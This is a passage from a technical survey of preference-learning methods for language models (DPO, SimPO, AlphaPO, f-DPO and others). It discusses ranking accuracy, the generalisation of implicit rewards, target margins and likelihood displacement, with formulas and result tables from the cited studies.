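Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because a deployed model samples from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference. However, they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. An answer with a log probability of −100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the policy will almost never generate it. How the policy ranks two such answers is therefore little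 evidence of what it does generate.

### How well trained models rank answers

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for more than a dozen open models on six preference data sets, using samples of up to 1,000 examples from each. Most models with preference training ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. For two of them, the results include the same model before DPO:

| | HH, raw | HH, normalised | AlpacaFarm, raw | AlpacaFarm, normalised |
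|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| GPT-2, no preference training | 46.0% | 49.9% | 40.2% | 50.2% |

DPO changed no accuracy figure by more than 1.4 points, and even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, comes close to the others. Accuracy is below 50% before length normalisation, largely because preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log probability. Normalising by length brings accuracy to about chance on HH and slightly above chance on AlpacaFarm.

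Results on two of the other data sets need careful interpretation. On Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, most of the 7-billion-parameter models had a length-normalised accuracy above 90%, but so did models without any preference training. On UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, every model scored below 4%. Random guessing would score 4.2%.

Even a perfectly trained policy might rank some pairs wrongly, because the KL penalty ties it to the reference model. Chen and colleagues therefore work out how a perfect policy would rank each pair. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the winner, the solution of the RLHF objective satisfies

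$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The votes adjust the reference model's preference, and a smaller beta makes the adjustment larger. AlpacaFarm has four votes per pair, so the researchers could compute idealised ranking accuracy for five values of beta between 0.01 and 10. Zephyr's median idealised accuracy was 99% without length normalisation and 98% with it, compared with actual accuracies of 42% and 54%.

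The raw median looks too high. It corresponds to a beta of 1, where a three-to-one vote adds only 1.1 to the log ratio and a unanimous vote adds 6.9 (the researchers counted unanimity as 99.9% to avoid dividing by zero). The total log probabilities of two answers can easily differ by tens, so adding such small amounts should leave many pairs in the wrong order. At a beta of 0.1, the same votes add 11 and 69, which makes a large gap between ideal and actual accuracy easier to believe.

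The idealised policy also uses the raters' votes on the test pairs themselves, whereas Zephyr learned its preferences from UltraFeedback. Part of the gap therefore comes from the ordinary difficulty of generalising to new data.

A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on the training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH with DPO, three times each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the reward gap in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

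### Why a falling loss can leave the ranking wrong

A short theorem by Chen and colleagues relates the loss on a pair to its ranking. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model favours the loser, and $m$ the amount by which the policy favours the winner, both in log probability:

$$c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}, \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

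Rearranging the terms of the DPO loss for this pair gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m + c)\big).$$

The ranking is right when $m$ is at least zero. Since the loss falls as $m$ rises, the ranking is right exactly when the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, its value at $m = 0$. The table below lists these thresholds for $\beta = 0.1$, and its last column gives the pair's weight in the update when the ranking becomes right.

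| $c$ | Loss needed for the right ranking | Weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every preference pair starts training with a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. If the reference model already favours the preferred response by 10, the trained model still ranks the pair correctly unless the loss rises above 1.31. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 50, the loss can fall from 0.69 to 0.01 while the ranking is still wrong, and by then the pair has almost no influence on training.

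A difference in length alone can make $c$ this large. In the pair whose winner is twice as long, the reference model gives the loser a total log probability 52.5 higher than the winner's, even though the winner's average per token is slightly higher (−1.1 against −1.15). The policy has moved 12.5 in the winner's favour and the loss has fallen to 0.25, but it would have to fall to 0.005 for the raw ranking to be correct. Chen and colleagues also found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

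The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any model and any data. It does not explain why training stops before the loss is low enough, or imply that DPO has failed at its own objective. For example, if three out of four raters prefer the winner, the best policy predicts a 75% preference, which at a beta of 0.1 means a shift of 11 towards the winner. When $c$ is above 11, a policy that fits the votes perfectly still gives the loser the higher probability. A smaller beta allows larger shifts, but the policy must always move by the full $c$ to reverse a ranking. IPO has a similar limit because its loss is zero at a fixed shift, whatever the value of $c$.

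*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the fading weight "premature satisfaction" and drops the reference term from pairs in which the reference model favours the loser. When $c$ is 10 and beta is 0.1, such a pair then starts with a weight of 0.73 and still has a weight of 0.5 when the model begins to rank it correctly. However, if the log probabilities are plain sums, the reference model will favour the loser in many of these pairs only because the winner is longer, and dropping the reference term would bring back the length problem that the reference model had reduced. *FocalPO* (2025) instead concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

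Choosing different data can also make $c$ smaller. Shao and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's original answers with answers the model generated to the same prompts. The reference model's preferences between the generated answers were closer to zero on average and less spread out. With such data, a modest shift is enough to correct most rankings, so reward accuracy and ranking accuracy should agree more often.

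Besides the reference model, uneven numbers of comparisons between answers can also cause wrong rankings. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, and raising the probability of A lowers that of B. When the data contained 50 comparisons between A and C but five for each of the other pairs, DPO gave A a probability of 0.47, C 0.32 and B, the best answer, 0.21. With ten comparisons for each pair, B came first. A language model has far more parameters, but its answers also depend on shared parameters, so frequent comparisons can still affect the ranking of answers that rarely appear in the data.

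### SimPO's ranking comparison

SimPO's reward is a response's average log probability times a constant, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average log probability. Meng and colleagues found that the two rankings often conflict with DPO. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log probability. They also report that SimPO had consistently higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, and they suggest that this leads to better answers.

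The first finding confirms that DPO's reward is a poor predictor of average log probability, but it is not a fair comparison of the methods. SimPO trains directly on average log probability, so it should do well on any test that uses that measure. A comparison by log ratio to the starting model would favour DPO in the same way. This objection applies less to the reward accuracy result, which is based on each method's own reward.

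The average is also a doubtful quantity to check, because chat models do not normally use it when they generate text. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so a high length-normalised accuracy may have little practical meaning. Raw accuracy matches the distribution the model samples from, but it penalises preferred responses that are longer. SimPO's ranking results are therefore better evidence that it fits preference labels well than that models trained with it write better answers. In SimPO's own experiments, reward accuracy kept rising with the target margin even after the win rate had begun to fall.

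### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues saw ranking accuracy and win rate diverge in a similar way within a single DPO run. They tracked Pythia 2.8B through one pass over HH and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's. Both measures rose at first, but once the model's weights had moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Test loss was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

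They then varied the reference model's influence by multiplying $c$ in the loss by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 2, where 1 gives ordinary DPO. The two measures moved together when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more and tended to diverge at lower values. Distance from the reference model may not be the only cause of this divergence, because reducing $\gamma$ also brings the reward closer to a plain summed log probability, which encourages long and repetitive text.

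The researchers suspect that widening the reward gap too much damages abilities the model gained in pretraining. The form of the loss suggests how this could happen. Early updates can teach general habits, such as answering the question directly, which make the winning responses in the data more probable and also improve the policy's own answers. Later updates can reduce the loss by adjusting the probabilities of particular texts in the data, even though the policy no longer writes texts like them. The loss does not constrain what the policy writes instead.

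*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared online and offline training by using the trained policies to classify preference pairs. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of pairs correctly, well ahead of online policies, although the online policies had the same loss function and wrote better answers. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that this difference persisted across loss types and in larger models. Offline training repeatedly adjusts the policy on the kind of pairs used in the classification test, while online training adjusts it on its own latest answers.

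A model can get better at ranking answers without getting worse at generating them. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) trained models on ranked lists of answers instead of single pairs. All the methods it compared improved the correlation between the model's ranking and the target ranking, and the paper's own variants also had the highest win rates against the starting models on AlpacaEval. PL-DPO, an older list-based method, had a win rate of 68.9% when applied to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 48.6% when applied to an 8-billion-parameter one, so better ranking brought no gain in answer quality on the larger model.

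### How well implicit rewards generalise

The implicit reward can also score answers that the policy did not write. An explicit reward model, the separate network used in RLHF, does the same, and one can train both from the same language model with the same pairs and loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two on models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training data set, neither had a clear advantage, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other data sets, it was more accurate in over 90% of them. DPO's implicit reward lost 3% of accuracy on average on these other data sets, and at most 7%.

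Ranking accuracy matters most when a developer uses the reward to label new data. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward to choose winning and losing responses. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. They dispute some researchers' suggestion that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn both. To score correct answers above incorrect ones by a gap of $\delta$, a policy needs to raise the correct answers' combined probability by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for a gap of 1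 and a beta of 0.1. If the reference model almost never produces a correct answer, the policy can have perfect reward accuracy and still almost never produce one.

An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle whose correct answer is a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained as an implicit reward, identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but generated no correct routes. The explicit model identified the correct route in 98.0% of pairs.

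Razin and colleagues propose instead that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens in an answer. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the answer, a list of numbers $h$ that largely reflects meaning. If training changes only the final layer, one update on a pair changes the score of a new answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_y,\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle.$$

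Training raises an explicit reward model's score for a new answer if the answer's representation is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's, whatever words it contains. For an implicit reward, the formula compares the answers token by token, and the sign of each term depends on whether the tokens match. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the alternatives at that position. Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one but uses different words.

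In a simple experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer a few fixed replies that agreed with a statement to a few that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these replies perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases of the replies perfectly, but the implicit models ranked them correctly only about 2% of the time. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that training had made the implicit models prefer the replies that disagreed when the wording changed.

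The difference is smaller with realistic data. These are average accuracies for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
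| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, which fits the token-level account. That account does not explain why implicit rewards did better when models trained on chat data had to judge mathematics and code. The two studies' results also differ on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap, so SimPO's formula is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

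More recent work supports the general result. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, compared an explicit reward model with a DPO policy, both from Tülu 3 8B. The explicit model was better at ranking pairs and at choosing the best of several answers, and its rankings were more consistent. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trained both kinds of reward on randomly assigned labels. The implicit reward memorised the labels and got worse on clean data, while the explicit model hardly fitted them. The paper attributes this to the implicit reward's flexibility, since it can give every token in every position its own log ratio.

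### The reward-generation gap

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward-generation gap" for the mismatch between what these methods optimise and how a model writes. A model writes from left to right, so a poor start can spoil everything after it, but the reward gives the first token no more weight than the last. The preferred answer can therefore have a much higher total reward than the rejected one even when their openings score about the same. In that case, training has done little to steer the model towards the better opening.

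To see how early quality differences appear in a response, the researchers cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two models complete the openings, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of the preferred responses' openings scored higher than completions of the rejected ones, even when the openings were short. The gap grew with the length of the opening, but at a decreasing rate.

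Their remedy, POET, cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. This puts more emphasis on early tokens and also equalises the token counts, so its success alone does not show which of the two matters. Their tests on Mistral-Base help to separate them. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 12.9% | 20.0% |
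| First half of each answer | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Weights that decay with position (Shao and colleagues) | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| Equal number of randomly chosen tokens (SamPO) | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| Both answers cut to the shorter length (POET) | 24.7% | 24.2% |

For DPO, randomly choosing equal numbers of tokens from both answers produced most of POET's gain, while keeping only the first half of each answer produced much less. This suggests that unequal token counts, which the summed reward handles badly, did more harm than neglecting early tokens. The DPO baseline is also weaker than the one Gorbatovski and colleagues obtained with a smaller beta, so some of the improvement may come from a change in the scale of the reward.

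SimPO already divides its reward by answer length, and only POET improved SimPO. This may be because POET cuts both answers at the same point, so it compares tokens in the same positions. A longer answer then no longer gains from its more predictable later tokens.

The case for focusing on early tokens is stronger in safety training, where the first words often determine whether a model refuses. Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-Base on pairs of safer and less safe answers, then tested it on 500 harmful requests. The share of safe responses was 45.2% with ordinary DPO and 82.1% with POET. POET can also make results worse if it cuts off the part that made the preferred answer better. In one Llama 3 setting, the shortened answers kept the original order of quality in 93.8% of pairs, and SimPO's win rate fell by 2.8 points. The risk is greatest for tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive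 part of an answer may be its last line.

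## The target margin and the shape of the reward curve

Besides averaging log probabilities, SimPO adds a target margin, a fixed number $\gamma$ that the loss subtracts from the gap between the two rewards:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Meng and colleagues note that work on Bradley-Terry models calls a term like the target margin a home advantage. Here the losing answer has the advantage, so the winning answer needs a higher reward to offset it.

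### How the margin changes the gradient

A pair's weight in each update becomes $\sigma(\gamma - \text{reward gap})$, so a positive margin raises the weight of every pair. Take the earlier pair in which the winner averages −1.0 per token and the loser −1.2. With SimPO's settings for Mistral-Base, a beta of 2 and a margin of 1.6, the reward gap is 0.4. The margin raises the loss from 0.51 to 1.46 and the weight from 0.40 to 0.77. The weight falls to one half when the gap reaches 1.6, which makes a typical token of the winner 2.2 times as probable as one of the loser. Training continues beyond that point because the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows. IPO instead penalises gaps both above and below its target.

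Setting the margin to zero lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% on Mistral-Base, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct, where the tuned margin was just 0.3 to begin with. Adding a fixed margin to DPO did not help. The win rate went from 15.1% to 15.2% on Mistral-Base and from 26.8% to 23.0% on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues think this is because DPO already has a margin for each pair, supplied by the reference model:

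$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

In the example pair, with a beta of 0.1, this margin is −5.25 because the reference model gives the longer winner a much lower total log-probability. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* puts a floor under the margin. The floor's exact shape made little difference on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where three degrees of smoothing gave length-controlled win rates between 48.3% and 49.6%.

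### What happens as the margin grows

When Meng and colleagues increased SimPO's margin on Mistral-Base, the win rate rose and then fell, although reward accuracy kept improving. The reward gaps also became more spread out, and the average log probability of the winning responses dropped. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, and they warn that a large margin can lead to degeneration.

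Part of the explanation may simply be that a larger margin gives every pair more weight, including pairs the policy already ranks correctly, so one pass through the data moves the policy further. This can improve reward accuracy even when it does not improve the policy's own answers, as in Chen and colleagues' long DPO run.

In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the same rise and fall in win rate, and also that answers get longer as the margin increases. They attribute this to the margin dominating the length-normalised reward difference in the loss. It does dominate in the sense that, with a large margin, the policy learns almost equally from pairs it ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. Suppose beta is 2.5 and the policy ranks one pair correctly and another incorrectly, each by a difference of 0.1 in average log probability. Without a margin the pairs' weights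 are 0.44 and 0.56, but with a margin of 2.5 they are 0.90 and 0.94.

This doesn't explain the extra length. The margin is the same for long and short answers, and the gradient still divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens. A more likely reason is that heavier weights move the policy further towards whatever the data already favour, including longer answers. If so, a higher learning rate should have a similar effect. The margin also explains little of the difference between models. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-Instruct had a target gap of 0.12 per token and its answers became 31% longer, while Llama-3-Instruct had a target gap of 0.56 and its answers became 5% shorter.

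### Likelihood displacement

The drop in the winners' probability is an example of what Razin, Malladi and colleagues call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a fall in the average log probability of preferred answers while the preference loss also falls. This can happen whenever the loser's log probability falls faster than the winner's. The lost probability must go to other answers. The displacement is benign if these are about as good as the preferred answer, and they call it catastrophic if the other answers are much worse.

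Earlier explanations had blamed long answers, conflicts between training examples or limited model capacity. To test whether displacement needs such complications, the researchers trained models with DPO on a single prompt that called for a one-token answer. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
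|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

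When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The reason lies in how a model scores tokens. It gives each token $z$ a vector $W_z$ and scores the token by the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$, the hidden representation of the text so far. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", an update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". A step of size 1 in the resulting direction, (0, −1), changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both. This happens because subtracting two similar vectors cancels most of what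 they share, which here includes their negative meaning.

For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the vectors $h$ over all positions in the winner and the loser, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took five groups of 512 pairs spanning the lowest to the highest scores, and trained a separate model on each. Preferred answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost increasing amounts as the group's score rose. The edit distance between the two answers, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

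A longer loser also raises the score, because nearly all the inner products between these vectors are positive. High-scoring pairs therefore often have a loser that is longer than the winner. If shorter winners lose the most probability, displacement could be another reason why DPO learns little about writing short answers, though this is a conjecture. Discarding high-scoring pairs would leave mostly pairs whose winner is longer, so the researchers normalised the score by length before using it as a filter.

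### When displacement does harm

Safety training gives the clearest example of harm. Razin, Malladi and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to every unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. Training aimed only to make the models refuse, but DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

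Adding an imitation term prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates further. These pairs more often contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so the improvement may come as much from a clearer training signal as from less displacement.

Displacement often seems harmless in ordinary chat training. Im and colleagues' explanation is that a few outlier tokens can lower an answer's total log probability even when almost every other token becomes more probable. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO changed the log probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer typically fell by about 10. If 199 tokens gain 0.02 each and one loses 10, the answer's log probability falls by about 6. When Im and colleagues added a penalty that mainly affects these outliers, the model's AlpacaEval score rose by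 more than 20% in relative terms, and its results on general benchmarks improved by more than 9%.

Preventing displacement is not always worthwhile. When Meng and colleagues added an imitation term to SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. In mathematics, changing one token can make a correct answer wrong, so a preferred answer that loses probability is harder to replace with an equally good one.

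Work from 2026 continues to seek narrower remedies. *ACPO* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. Under DPO, the preferred answer's reward rose briefly and then declined. Scaling the rejected answer's reward separately kept the preferred one near +10 while the rejected one fell to about −20. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that the updates to the two answers are too closely coupled, and places a gate inside the reward gap.

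Researchers also disagree about whether to discard difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps them in a training curriculum, and on Llama 3 8B this outperformed two methods that add a term to protect the preferred response's probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps them, but uses them only as comparisons rather than training on them with a margin-based loss.

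### AlphaPO's reward curve

Gupta, Tang and colleagues try to control displacement by changing the curve that converts an answer's probability into a reward. AlphaPO keeps SimPO's division by length and adds a parameter $\alpha$:

$$r_\alpha(y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - \pi_\theta(y)^{-\alpha/|y|}}{\alpha} = \beta\,\frac{1 - \bar p(y)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As before, $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The next table applies the formula to the same example pair, with a beta of 1:

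| $\alpha$ | Reward | Winner | Loser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (linear) | $\bar p - 1$ | −0.63 | −0.70 | 0.07 |
| 0, as a limit (SimPO) | $\log \bar p$ | −1.00 | −1.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | $4\,(1 - \bar p^{-0.25})$ | −1.14 | −1.40 | 0.26 |
| 1 (inverse-linear) | $1 - 1/\bar p$ | −1.72 | −2.32 | 0.60 |

Alpha changes the scale of the reward as well as its shape. Raising alpha from 0 to 1 triples the gap for this pair, much as a larger beta would.

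A toy example from the paper shows the effect on training. Each answer has one token, beta is 1, and there is no target margin. In a correctly ranked pair the winner's log probability is −1 and the loser's is −2, and in a wrongly ranked pair these are swapped. The gradient's size is the pair's weight times a second factor, which depends on how steep the reward curve is at the two probabilities:

| $\alpha$ | Weight, correct order | Steepness factor | Gradient, correct order | Gradient, wrong order |
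|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 4.67 | 1.26 | 3.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 8.69 | 1.63 | 7.05 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 47.21 | 0.44 | 46.77 |
| 2 | 0.00000000006 | 383.34 | 0.00000002 | 383.34 |

These figures assume that the model parameter changes both probabilities at the same rate, although the paper's text sets the winner's rate to zero.

At a strongly negative alpha, the curve is almost flat for improbable answers, so no pair has much effect on the model. At a large positive alpha, the curve is so steep that a correctly ranked pair already has a huge reward gap, and its weight is close to zero. In both cases, training largely stops once the ranking is right. But at a large positive alpha, the gradient on a wrongly ranked pair grows without limit. In full training runs on Mistral and Gemma 2 with alpha between −2 and 2, displacement was greatest when alpha was near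 zero and smaller towards both ends of the range.

The best values of alpha were 0.25 for Mistral and Llama 3 and 0.1 for Gemma 2. Gupta, Tang and colleagues say this is because a positive alpha displaces probability less aggressively than SimPO does. Their toy example does not support this for small values, because the gradient at 0.25 is larger than SimPO's in both columns. Another derivation in the paper suggests that no single value keeps every winner from losing probability. If an update tends to move both answers' probabilities in the same direction, the winner gains probability when alpha is high enough in a wrongly ranked pair, or low enough in a correctly ranked one.

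### AlphaPO's results

Gupta, Tang and colleagues compared the three methods on pairs of the models' own answers. They used a reward model, either PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM, to choose the winners and losers.

| | | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, PairRM | DPO | 21.96% | 22.16% | 2,034 | 14.8% |
| | SimPO | 29.71% | 31.12% | 2,330 | 21.5% |
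| | AlphaPO | 33.03% | 34.12% | 2,097 | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | DPO | 39.18% | 36.84% | 1,885 | 34.1% |
| | SimPO | 42.05% | 36.90% | 1,759 | 32.8% |
| | AlphaPO | 45.37% | 40.97% | 1,820 | 34.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | DPO | 47.19% | 45.61% | 1,974 | 35.5% |
| | SimPO | 51.66% | 46.54% | 1,806 | 35.4% |
| | AlphaPO | 53.01% | 47.64% | 1,794 | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | DPO | 67.83% | 65.77% | 2,042 | 60.7% |
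| | SimPO | 73.72% | 67.36% | 1,832 | 59.0% |
| | AlphaPO | 74.13% | 65.89% | 1,802 | 57.7% |

With PairRM data, AlphaPO's length-controlled win rate is 3.3 points above SimPO's on both Mistral and Llama 3. Longer answers do not explain this lead, since AlphaPO's are 10% shorter than SimPO's on Mistral and only 3% longer on Llama 3. With ArmoRM data, the lead shrinks to 1.4 points on Llama 3 and 0.4 on Gemma 2, neither much larger than the standard error. On Gemma 2, AlphaPO also has a lower raw win rate than SimPO and the lowest Arena-Hard score of the three methods.

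The shape of the curve may not explain all of the improvement. AlphaPO's best run on Llama 3 with PairRM data had a target gap of 1.0 per token, while SimPO's had 0.55. On Mistral and on Llama 3 with ArmoRM data, AlphaPO used a higher learning rate. Gemma 2 is the only case where alpha alone differed, and it shows the smallest gain. The search for AlphaPO's settings started from SimPO's published ones and went further, so SimPO might also have improved with the same extra search.

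### Changing the divergence

AlphaPO's curve comes from f-DPO, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived by replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with other measures of drift. These measures, called f-divergences, have the form

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u)\big], \qquad u = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

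The implicit reward is then $\beta f'(u)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. The unknown constant still cancels as long as $f'$ is invertible and undefined at zero, which guarantees that the optimal policy gives every answer some probability. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH with six divergences. The table also gives the rewards for the example pair, whose log ratios to the reference model are 10 and −2.5, without beta or additive constants:

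| Divergence | Reward | Winner | Loser | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log u$ | 10 | −2.5 | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log \frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.69 | −1.9 | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| Alpha, 0.3 | $(1 - u^{-0.3})/0.3$ | 3.2 | −3.7 | 59.8% | 12.85 |
| Alpha, 0.5 | $(1 - u^{-0.5})/0.5$ | 2.0 | −5.0 | 61.7% | 12.90 |
| Alpha, 0.7 | $(1 - u^{-0.7})/0.7$ | 1.4 | −6.8 | 57.4% | 12.98 |
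| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | −0.00005 | −12.2 | 54.3% | 13.01 |

The other divergences gave more varied answers, but none was more accurate than DPO. Gupta, Tang and colleagues believe that alpha helps in AlphaPO because of the division by length, and the formulas make this plausible. In f-DPO, $u$ is a ratio of whole-answer probabilities, and log ratios in the tens are common. When an answer has lost probability, the alpha and forward KL rewards fall exponentially with the drop in its log ratio, so a few pairs can dominate training. The Jensen-Shannon reward is close to DPO's in this range, which may be why its accuracy is also close to DPO's. AlphaPO's division by length keeps the exponent small. However, the comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and data, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues kept DPO's training settings for every divergence.

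In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) choose the divergence specifically to limit displacement. They prove that the DPO loss also solves a weaker problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the data. In that problem, if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy cuts the probability of every answer in the data to 37% of its reference value or less. The KL divergence's function, $u \log u$, has its minimum at that figure. A function with its minimum at 1 or above avoids this result but does not by itself rule out displacement.

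Pipano and colleagues chose the reward $\beta (\log u)/u$ for their method, SquaredPO. It acts like DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as an answer loses probability. The reward peaks when an answer is 2.7 times as probable as under the reference model, so raising a preferred answer's probability further brings no benefit. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO.

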